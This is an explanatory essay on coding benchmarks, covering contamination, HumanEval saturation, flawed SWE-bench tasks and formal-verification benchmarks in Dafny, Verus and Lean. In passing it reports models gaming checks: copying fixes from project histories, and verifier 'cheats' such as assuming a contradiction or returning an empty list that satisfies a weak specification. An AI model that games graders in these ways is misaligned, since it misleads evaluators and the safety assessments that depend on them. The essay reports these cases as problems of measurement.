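In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (February 2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues measured how common such resemblances are in the public training data of the model Olmo 3. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are training items that pose the same task as a test problem, pose a more general version of it, or supply the idea needed to solve it. They searched 1% of the data from the main training phase and all of it from the later phases, and used a language model to judge the closest matches.

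They found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem they checked. OpenAI's 50-character search for GPT-4 would have caught only 0.27% of the duplicate pairs, and all the standard filters they tried would together have caught 0.57%.

To measure the effect, they trained Olmo 3 further on newly written duplicates of half of the MBPP problems. Its score rose by 8.7 percentage points on that half and by 7.2 on the other half. They used HumanEval as a control and expected little change, but the HumanEval score rose from 55.3% to 67.0%. Training on exact copies of the same MBPP problems lowered it to 49.2%, and training on items that looked similar but weren't duplicates lowered it to 53.1%.

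The HumanEval score rose by nearly 12 points, which is large even with a margin of error of several points in each condition. None of the added exercises was a deliberate copy of a HumanEval problem, so simple recall is unlikely to explain the rise. The model apparently got better at short Python exercises in general, which is a real but narrow skill. By contrast, on MuSR, a set of logical stories, training on duplicates raised scores by about 20 points but had no effect on a related benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern, in which the gain extends only to other problems in the same benchmark, shallow generalization.

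Removing every semantic duplicate from the training data may not be desirable. One of the MBPP duplicates found there flattens a list of lists into a single list. Programmers ordinarily learn to do this, and a model that had never seen it would be worse at programming. The problem is that the benchmark uses exercises so common that training and test data inevitably overlap.

### Memory and ability in the rise since 2021

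Between Codex in 2021 and GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI's best single-attempt score on HumanEval rose from 28.8% to 67.0%. Contamination probably explains only a small part of this increase. If GPT-4 had failed every problem that OpenAI's search flagged, it would still have solved about 49% of HumanEval, far more than Codex. This is not a strict lower limit, because the search will have missed reworded copies. But GPT-4 also did far better than GPT-3.5 on the LeetCode problems OpenAI tested it on, and the same kind of search found no overlap between those problems and the training data.

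Horace He's experiment with Codeforces is consistent with this. Even the easiest contest problems are harder than most of HumanEval, and they were near the limit of what GPT-4 could solve. Remembering a solution helps most on problems like that. It adds almost nothing on a problem like `incr_list`, which Codex could already solve nine times out of ten in 2021.

Scores near the top are much harder to interpret. The two base models with the highest scores in Qin and colleagues' test are also the two that reproduced most of HumanEval. ERNIE's 100% is therefore almost no evidence of its ability to program, and its lead over Hy3-preview doesn't show that it is better at programming. ERNIE's average across all 20 benchmarks in the test was the highest of the four models, but it fell to the lowest once leaked items counted as wrong.

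Hy3-preview and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are better evidence of real progress. Hy3-preview solved about 89% of the problems it did not reproduce, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 75%, almost the same as their scores on the full set. Their training data may have included reworded versions of the remaining problems too, but their scores don't depend on the problems they reproduced. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against reading their results as proof that progress on benchmarks is an illusion. Models did become much better at writing short Python functions after 2021, but a HumanEval score alone no longer shows which of two strong models is better at it.

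## 2024 to 2026: saturation, and the tests that replaced HumanEval

HumanEval scores passed 90% in May 2024, when OpenAI reported 90.2% for GPT-4o. Anthropic reported 92.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month later. Less than three years earlier, Codex had scored 28.8%. By February 2025, both companies had dropped HumanEval from their main results tables. The tables for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 instead included SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix problems in real software.

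### What a two-point lead is worth

Each HumanEval problem is worth 0.61 of a percentage point, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o amounts to about three problems. Another set of 164 similar problems could easily have reversed it. If a model can solve a share *p* of all such problems, the standard error of its score on *n* of them is:

```
SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )
```

For a pass rate of 90% on 164 problems, the standard error is 2.3 points. The difference between two scores includes the errors of both, so its standard error here is about 3.1 points, well above the 1.8-point lead.

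That figure assumes that the two models faced separate sets of problems. In fact they faced the same ones, and a problem that is easy for one model is usually easy for the other. An easy set therefore raises both scores and leaves the difference between them almost unchanged. Comparing the models problem by problem removes this shared noise. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that model A solves 151 problems and model B solves 148:

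| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 146 | 5 |
| A fails | 2 | 11 |

Only the seven problems on which the models differ help decide which is better. The standard error of the difference is now about √7/164, or 1.6 points, half the earlier figure.

The lead is still unconvincing. If the models were equally good, each of the seven problems would be like a coin toss, and seven tosses give a split at least as uneven as five to two 45% of the time. The smallest lead that would bring that probability below the customary 5% is six wins and no losses, or 3.7 points. Real models nearly always lose a few problems and so need a larger lead, which fits *Eval-Arena*'s finding that no difference below 4.9 points on HumanEval was significant. Once a model solves 159 problems, no rival can beat it by this standard, because only five problems are left to win.

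### When a perfect score is out of reach

Some benchmark problems cannot be solved honestly. The description may contradict the tests, or a test may reject every correct program, as Lozhkov and colleagues found in MBPP. If five HumanEval problems were flawed in this way, a model that wrote a correct program for every description would score 97.0%. A weaker model could get the same score by failing five sound problems and passing the five flawed ones from memory. A score above 97.0% would then be evidence of lucky guesses or contamination.

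The highest score a model could legitimately reach on HumanEval is unknown. Baidu's ERNIE base model scored 100%, but it had memorized nearly all of the problems. A few problem descriptions contain wrong examples, though a model can ignore these and still pass. The better-known fault is that the tests accept some wrong programs. These errors mattered little in 2021, when Codex solved 29% of the problems with one attempt at each, but they are as large as the gaps between the highest-scoring models.

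### SWE-bench and its cleaned version

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or change request) that the project's programmers have already resolved. An agent receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, and edits the files. Hidden tests then grade the result. Some failed before the programmers' fix and passed after it, so they check whether the agent has resolved the issue. Others passed both before and after, so they check whether the agent has broken other parts of the software.

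This is much closer to a programmer's job than completing one short function. But the project's programmers wrote the tests to check their own fix, and other correct fixes may fail them. One issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reports that a function ignores an option called `copy`. The hidden test requires the function to warn users that the option is deprecated, in the exact words the programmers chose in a discussion the agent cannot see.

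OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company worked with SWE-bench's creators to remove such tasks. OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers on each. They rated from 0 to 3 how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a correct fix. A single rating of 2 or 3 excluded a task. By this standard, 38.3% of the descriptions were too vague and 61.1% of the tasks had unfair tests. The review excluded 68.3% of the tasks in all, and OpenAI acknowledged that this strict rule probably removed some good ones. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified, which it released in August 2024. "Verified" here means that people checked the tasks, and the benchmark involves no formal proofs.

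GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if many of the excluded tasks had been impossible. Most of the remaining tasks were small. The reviewers estimated that an experienced programmer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 and more than an hour for only 45.

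### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 23, 2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious flaws.

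The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a detail the description never mentioned. In a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so an agent that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails before the tests check its code. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, the programmers of SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three issues at once, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

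The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them honestly, the ceiling would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. This ceiling is rough because OpenAI described the tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be passable. The audit also left out the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, so it was poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong fixes.

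OpenAI also found that models had memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require an `edit_only` parameter that the task description does not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. Overly strict tests thus make the effect of contamination worse, because a model trained on the project's release notes can supply the required name, while one without that training can write a correct fix and fail.

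To look for more cases, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models about every task for up to 15 turns. Because GPT-5 had the answers, a second model checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. From a short hint, GPT-5.2-Chat produced the exact fix for one Django task. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced a fix when given only the task's identifier. OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model had memorized, so these examples show that the leak was real but not how much it raised scores. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

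### The retraction of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro comes from the company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that tracks models on a public dashboard, also adopted it. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes 731 public tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, whereas SWE-bench Verified has only Python. OpenAI found some leaked answers in SWE-Bench Pro, but fewer than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

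On the public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then ran a second audit and published it on July 8, 2026. An automatic filter used the instructions, tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests several times for each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers 249 (34.1%). The company estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

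If 249 tasks are broken, 482 are sound. The best score, 80.3%, means 587 passes, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Some of these have tests that check too little and let incomplete fixes through, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. That leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with overly strict tests or with vague or misleading descriptions. The model may have guessed what the tests required from the style of the surrounding code, or it may already have had the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' recorded histories.

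Outsiders can't recalculate the scores using only the sound tasks. OpenAI released all its reviewers' ratings in 2024, but Ganhotra notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) that the company did not publish task-by-task results for either later audit. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with such records and a second score on any cleaner subset. Developers have added some warnings themselves. In its April 2026 launch post for GPT-5.5, OpenAI attached a note about evidence of memorization to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score. The post also reported a score of 73.1% on an internal benchmark that nobody outside the company can check.

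### Why the errors matter for safety decisions

OpenAI uses coding benchmarks to assess risk as well as to advertise its models. Its Preparedness Framework is a policy for tracking abilities that could make a model dangerous and deciding what to do about them. In 2024 one of the risks tracked was a model's ability to act on its own, and completing software tasks without help was a key part of the "Medium" level for that risk. OpenAI used SWE-bench, among other tests, to judge whether a model had reached that level.

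A test that rejects correct fixes can make a model look less capable than it is, so a developer might release it without the precautions it needs. If the answers have leaked, a model can look more capable than it is by recalling them, which can lead a developer to restrict a harmless model or misjudge how fast abilities are growing. In the July 2026 audit, OpenAI warned of flawed evaluations "misrepresenting safety cases and affecting research priorities". A safety case is a developer's argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

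Even a sound test can underestimate a model, because the score depends on the software that turns the model into an agent. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks with early software of this kind and 28.3% with better software. People outside OpenAI can build better agents after a model's release, so the framework calls for repeated testing during and after training. No single benchmark determines the risk level, and OpenAI said SWE-bench covered only a narrow part of the ability in question.

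### Whether private tests last longer

After both audits, OpenAI called for new benchmarks written specifically to test models, and after the first it also asked for them to be private. Keeping a benchmark private prevents leaks, but it may still saturate. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied this with 60 text benchmarks, including HumanEval. They drew most of them from 61 reports by major developers, and 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and top scores.

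They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score it seems to allow. If the top models are indistinguishable at a low score, they call it stagnated. To measure how far this has gone, they divide the gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error:

```
R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE
saturation index = exp(−R²)
```

The index is 1 when the five models are tied and approaches 0 as their scores spread out. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so in practice it doesn't distinguish saturation from stagnation.

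Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues count as high saturation. That number depends heavily on an unusual choice in the formula. The standard error uses the square root of the number of problems instead of the number itself, so 500 problems count as about 22. Akhtar and colleagues did this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen problems to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise have had tiny errors. The last column below recalculates their published examples with the ordinary standard error:

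| Benchmark | Problems | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Published index | Index with ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Akhtar and colleagues also recomputed the index with the ordinary error. The benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but only 18.3% stayed in the same one of five saturation levels. The claim that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated therefore depends heavily on which error is used. The diagnosis for HumanEval depends on it less. If the first- and fifth-ranked models solved 151 and 148 problems, HumanEval's index would be high either way, at 0.97 by the published formula and 0.71 with the ordinary error.

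Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and they conclude that hiding the test data does not prevent saturation. But they compared 56 public benchmarks with only four private ones, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Their conclusion is still plausible, because keeping a test secret stops models from memorizing the answers but doesn't stop them from improving until they solve nearly every problem.

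Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect of size is partly built into the index, since more problems mean a smaller standard error and a lower index value. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that saturation can be good news if it means models have mastered the task.

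### Measuring the length of tasks instead

A percentage cannot exceed 100, but tasks can always get longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses this to describe ability in units of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the models on the same tasks, and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

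```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)
```

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that probability is one half. If β were 1, a model with a 20-hour horizon would complete five-hour tasks 80% of the time.

The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20, 2026, and warned that these abilities were getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially. HumanEval can't measure this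 growth because a programmer can solve its problems in minutes.

METR's scale has no upper limit, but any set of tasks does. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly saturated the new set. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end was almost unconstrained because the set had so few tasks that the model might fail.

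The human times are another source of error. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for noise in them might shorten the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that METR had also introduced an error in the other direction by averaging only the successful human attempts. Including the failed ones lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this reanalysis, so the trend is better established than any single horizon.

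Equal percentage increases in time horizon may also not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

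A model's time horizon refers to the length of human work it can replace. METR (2026) warns against reading it as the time a model can work alone, since models usually finish much faster. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours without knowing the project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the extrapolation, which relied on a general index of model ability, and some from the messiness of real research.

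Progress also looks slower where no automatic check exists. Newsroom America describes a task in the November update that asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. HumanEval, SWE-bench and most of METR's earlier tasks leave out this kind of work because they need answers that a program can grade.

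### What HumanEval is still used for

The newer tests are slower and more expensive to run than HumanEval's 164 short functions, and many models are too weak for them. Small models and models partway through training have not saturated HumanEval, so it can still measure them. The *daVinci-LLM* study used it in 2026, and so did Spiesberger and colleagues, who saw Olmo 3 gain nearly 12 points. A change that large is much easier to interpret than a two-point difference near the maximum score.

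HumanEval also works as a regression check, a quick test of whether a change has broken something. If a developer compresses a model to make it cheaper to run and it then fails 25 problems it used to solve, something has gone wrong, even if the model had memorized every answer. Such a check needs only a stable set of tasks and a reliable grader.

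## 2023 to 2025: HumanEval problems with proofs in place of tests

While HumanEval scores were climbing towards the maximum, a smaller group of researchers began trying to check programs on every input instead of a thousand, an idea Liu and colleagues had left for future work. From 2023 they built sets of small programming problems in which a verifier determines whether a model's work is correct. Most of the early sets use Dafny, and several reuse problems from HumanEval or MBPP.

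### A HumanEval problem in Dafny

Problem 35, `max_element`, asks for the largest element of a list. Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, use nearly the same function as their running example. In Dafny it can look like this:

```dafny
method MaxElement(l: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |l| > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |l| ==> l[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < |l| && l[k] == m
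{
  m := l[0];
  for i := 1 to |l|
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> l[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && l[k] == m
  {
    if l[i] > m { m := l[i]; }
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition that rules out the empty list, which has no largest element. The two `ensures` lines are postconditions requiring that no element be larger than `m` and that `m` occur in the list. Without the second, a program could return 100 for the list `[1, 2, 3]`.

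Dafny's SMT solver, Z3, proves the loop correct by the same induction as for `incr_list`. It must also prove that reading `l[0]` is safe, which follows from the precondition.

An SMT solver proves a formula by searching for a counterexample and showing that none can exist. Take the claim that each pass preserves the first invariant, in the case where `l[i]` is larger than `m` and the program sets `m` to `l[i]`. A counterexample would be a position *k*, no later than *i*, whose element is larger than `l[i]`. The solver rules this out without the programmer writing any of the reasoning. The position can't be *i*, because `l[i]` isn't larger than itself, and it can't be earlier, because the invariant put all the earlier elements at or below the old `m`, which is smaller than `l[i]`.

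The programmer has to supply the invariants because the solver relies on them alone for facts about the loop after it ends. Without the second invariant, the solver could not prove that `m` came from the list. No algorithm can find suitable invariants for every loop, so writing them is a natural task for a language model.

### The first collections

Sun and colleagues wrote 60 textbook programs in Dafny, each with a docstring, a specification and code, and tested GPT-4 with different parts missing. Given the specification, GPT-4 wrote correct code for up to 53 programs. Given only the code, it wrote a correct specification and invariants for 41, with three tries and Dafny's error messages. Given only the docstring, it wrote everything else correctly for 24 on the first try.

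If a model writes both the program and the specification, Dafny can only confirm that the program satisfies the specification, not that either matches the docstring. Clover therefore adds checks in which GPT-4 rebuilds one part from another. For example, GPT-4 writes a new specification from the docstring, and Dafny tries to prove that it is equivalent to the original. With ten runs of each check, Clover accepted 52 of the 60 correct examples. It rejected all 240 examples that the researchers had deliberately broken, though Dafny alone would have accepted them all.

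In *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2024) wrote verified Dafny solutions to 50 MBPP problems by hand and asked GPT-4 to produce the specification, code and invariants for another 178. People then judged whether each verified answer had a meaningful specification. GPT-4 succeeded on 19% of the problems when it received only the English description, and on 10% when it also received the function's signature and some test cases. With step-by-step instructions and similar solved problems as examples, it succeeded on 58%, or 103 problems. Those 103 problems and the 50 solved by hand make up the Dafny-Synthesis dataset of 153 problems.

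The handwritten solutions had faults too. Clover's method could handle 33 of the 50, and Sun and colleagues found faults in six of those. In five, the docstring contradicted the precondition, and in the sixth, the postconditions were too weak.

DafnyBench requires much less of the model. Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues (2024) collected its 782 programs from GitHub (556), Dafny-Synthesis (164) and Clover (62). They deleted every invariant and assertion without marking where each had been, and the model has to restore enough of them for Dafny to verify the program, without changing the specification.

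Dafny verifies 26.9% of these programs without hints, so a model that returned every file unchanged would score 27%. The best score in 2024, 68% for Claude 3 Opus, corresponds to about 56% of the programs that needed hints. Models made limited use of Dafny's error messages. The best ones solved about 54% of the programs on the first attempt and levelled off near 65% after five.

### HumanEval in Dafny, Nagini and Verus

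In *Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?*, Shefer, Engel and colleagues (2025) translated HumanEval problems into 132 verified programs in Dafny and 106 in Nagini, a verifier for a subset of Python. They also contributed to human-eval-verus, a community collection that had 55 programs in March 2025. People wrote the specifications and proofs in all three.

Some problems are missing for lack of time, and others because they are poorly suited to verification. In Problem 67, for example, the program must compute the number of mangoes in a basket from the total number of fruits and the numbers of apples and oranges. The answer is a subtraction, so the specification would only repeat the program.

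Shefer and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different parts of each solution and asked for the rest. A problem counts as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of five runs, each with up to five rounds of correction:

| What the model received | Dafny | Nagini | Verus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and code | 86% | 66% | 45% |
| Code and helper functions | 79% | 54% | 31% |
| Specification | 86% | 63% | 36% |
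| Specification and English description | 82% | 63% | 40% |
| English description and helper functions | 61% | 42% | 24% |
| English description | 29% | 15% | 15% |

In Dafny, the model solved about as many problems when it had to write the code (114) as when the code was provided (113). Its scores fell sharply only when it had to write the specification from an English description.

The helper functions in the table are definitions that a specification relies on. Problem 8, `sum_product`, asks for the sum and the product of a list. Its Dafny specification defines a function `prod` that multiplies the first element by the product of the rest. A model without this definition has to write its own, and it might reasonably start from the last element instead. To grade the model's specification, the verifier must prove that it implies the reference specification, which requires proving by induction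 that the two definitions always agree. The verifier may not find that proof. Shefer and colleagues report that it sometimes failed even when the two definitions were indistinguishable, so the scores in the last row are probably too low.

Verus was harder partly because of its types. Its most common error was a type error, whereas Dafny's was a loop invariant that an iteration failed to preserve, which is a mistake in reasoning. In problem 9, `rolling_max`, for example, the model used a loop counter, which is a machine integer, where the Verus specification needed a mathematical integer.

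Models had also seen very little Verus code. Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, counted fewer than ten public Verus repositories. They had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters translate DafnyBench programs into Verus, repair the translations using the verifier's error messages, and use the successes as examples for the next round. To catch translations that had lost part of the specification, they prompted a model to satisfy each translated specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array, and discarded the translation if this worked. Given the resulting examples and the human-written specifications, the Llama model wrote code and proofs for 33% of the problems in human-eval-verus.

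### Why Lean asks more of the prover

Lean does not pass the whole program to a solver, so the model has to construct much more of the proof itself. *AlgoVeri* includes, in all three languages, the same verified program that searches a sorted list for the first value at least as large as a target. When the program finds such a value at position *i*, the proof must show that every later value is also at least as large as the target.

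In Dafny, a single `assert` line states this fact and the solver finds the reason. The Verus version also converts machine integers to mathematical ones and directs the solver to the two values it should compare. In Lean, the proof has to give the reason. A simplified version of the step is:

```lean
example (a : Nat → Int) (target : Int) (i j : Nat)
    (sorted : ∀ x y, x ≤ y → a x ≤ a y)
    (found : target ≤ a i) (later : i ≤ j) :
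    target ≤ a j :=
  Int.le_trans found (sorted i j later)
```

The last line uses the library rule `Int.le_trans` to combine two facts, that the target is at most the value at *i* and that the value at *i* is at most the value at *j*. A model has to supply the rule's name and use it in the right place.

In Lean, a statement proved by induction can serve the same purpose as a loop invariant. The difficult part is again choosing a statement strong enough that its truth at one step implies its truth at the next. HumanEval's problem 46 defines a sequence that begins 0, 0, 2, 0, with every later number the sum of the previous four. In experiments by Bursuc and colleagues, GPT-5 solved it in Lean with a program that keeps four consecutive numbers at a time and a proof by induction that all four are correct. A proof about the current number alone would fail, because the next number also depends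 on the three before the current one.

The extra work of writing proofs in Lean gives a stronger guarantee, because a small core program checks every proof. Relying on Dafny means trusting Z3, a large system in which researchers have repeatedly found bugs.

Human-eval-lean, the handwritten collection on Reservoir, is partly a test of how well Lean works for program verification without add-ons. Contributors write the program, the correctness theorem and the proof, leaving nothing for a model to supply. They may not import Lean's large mathematics library. If a proof needs a lemma that basic Lean lacks, they add it to the same file, which leaves a record of what was missing. The collection is still incomplete, and contributors may submit partial solutions with `sorry` in place of the proof.

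### The vericoding benchmark

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues combined many of these sources into one benchmark of 12,504 specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. Of these, 10,868 compiled and passed the quality checks. Only 484 of those come from HumanEval, with 162 in Dafny and 161 in each of the other two languages. The 161 in Lean are from CLEVER, which originally required models to write the specification too. Other tasks come from APPS, DafnyBench and the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work.

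Language models did most of the translating. For HumanEval, one model turned the Python problems into Dafny specifications and another judged the results. The Verus versions were translated from the Dafny ones. When a translation failed to compile, the model received the error messages and tried again. A model then compared each translation with its source, and people inspected a random sample.

Compiling is a weak check on a specification because placeholders can compile. One Dafny specification used a function for splitting text into lines but never defined it. In the Verus version, the translator added a function that always returns the word "dummy" and replaced the condition for valid input with `true`. Seven of the HumanEval specifications in Dafny and ten in Verus had placeholders of this kind.

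Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models. Each received a specification and had to write the program and its proof, usually with five attempts and the verifier's errors after each failure. The headline rates of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it:

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, any of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
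| All tasks, best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| HumanEval tasks, any of nine models | 93.2% | 26.1% | 8.1% |
| HumanEval tasks, best single model | 72.8% | 15.5% | 3.7% |

On HumanEval, the nine models together solved 151 problems in Dafny, 42 in Verus and 13 in Lean. At least one of the 13 Lean solutions met its specification without solving the problem. The task was to sort a list and remove repeats, but the specification also allowed an empty list as the output, so the model returned an empty list for every input.

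Adding an English description to the specification brought no significant gain. Bursuc and colleagues tested this on only one source, about 157 problems in Dafny and Verus. The share of problems that at least one model solved fell from 87.3% to 86.6% in Dafny and from 46.8% to 37.8% in Verus. This fits the earlier result of Shefer and colleagues, whose model did no better in Dafny when it also had the description. A complete specification already contains what the description would add.

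Bursuc and colleagues describe the progress on DafnyBench as a rise from 68% to 96% in just over a year, but the first figure is one model's score and the second is the combined score of nine. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 89%. On the programs that need hints, the single-model score still rose substantially, from about 56% to 85%. Some of this gain may have other causes, because the newer models could write answers twice as long and the programs from GitHub had been public since 2023 or earlier. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis that draws on the same experiments, treats the rise as progress in repairing proofs within a single program. DafnyBench does not test whether a model can work in several verification languages or build proofs inside a large project.

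### Why the three rates are hard to compare

The rates of 82%, 44% and 27% are not a reliable ranking of the languages because the tasks behind them differ. For the longest increasing subsequence problem, a program that always returns 0 satisfies the weak Dafny and Verus specifications, while the Lean specification requires the true length.

One source of tasks accounts for much of the gap between Verus and Lean. Bursuc and colleagues wrote 603 of the Lean tasks, all based on NumPy, using a new Lean feature for stating specifications. Models solved 7.6% of these, compared with 55.8% of the corresponding Verus tasks. Without this source, the rates would be about 33% in Lean and about 40% in Verus.

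The Lean rate also excludes 4,006 tasks from FVAPPS because their specifications are weaker. Dougherty and Mehta (2025), in *Proving the Coding Interview*, built FVAPPS by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet turn APPS problems into 4,715 Lean samples, typically with four theorems each. In their test on 406 theorems, Sonnet proved 121 (30%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro proved 74 (18%).

One FVAPPS problem asks for the least money that will win every vote in an election, where some voters need a bribe and others follow the crowd. Its four theorems require the cost to be nonnegative, to be no more than the price of bribing everyone, and to be zero in two easy cases. None requires the cost to be minimal, and a program that always returns 0 satisfies all four. A person who tried to solve the actual problem spent ten hours on the program and finished none of the proofs.

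Bursuc and colleagues found that at least one model solved 41.8% of the FVAPPS tasks. Including these tasks would have raised Lean's overall rate from 27% to about 36%.

### The same algorithms in all three languages

*AlgoVeri*, from February 2026, specifies 77 textbook algorithms with expert-written contracts (preconditions and postconditions) that have the same meaning in Dafny, Verus and Lean. For the longest increasing subsequence, all three versions require that some increasing subsequence have the returned length and that none be longer.

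Models had up to 15 rounds of correction. The scores below count a program only if the verifier accepted it and a language model judged that it used the requested algorithm:

| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 30.5% | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, best of ten runs | 28.6% | 10.4% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, best of ten runs | 29.9% | 13.0% | 6.5% |

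The second condition matters most in Dafny, where the verifier accepted 55.8% of Gemini's programs. Some of the rejected programs contained cheats, such as assuming a contradiction. Others used a simpler algorithm than requested, so they may have been correct but slow.

Dafny was the easiest language for every model, so its lead in the vericoding benchmark was not just a result of easier specifications. The order of Verus and Lean is less certain. GPT-OSS-120B solved 11 problems in Lean and eight in Verus, the reverse of the usual order, though the difference could be chance. Even with identical contracts, the results can't separate the difficulty of a language from how much of it a model saw in training. The Lean contracts also follow a form shared with the other two languages, which a Lean programmer would not always use.

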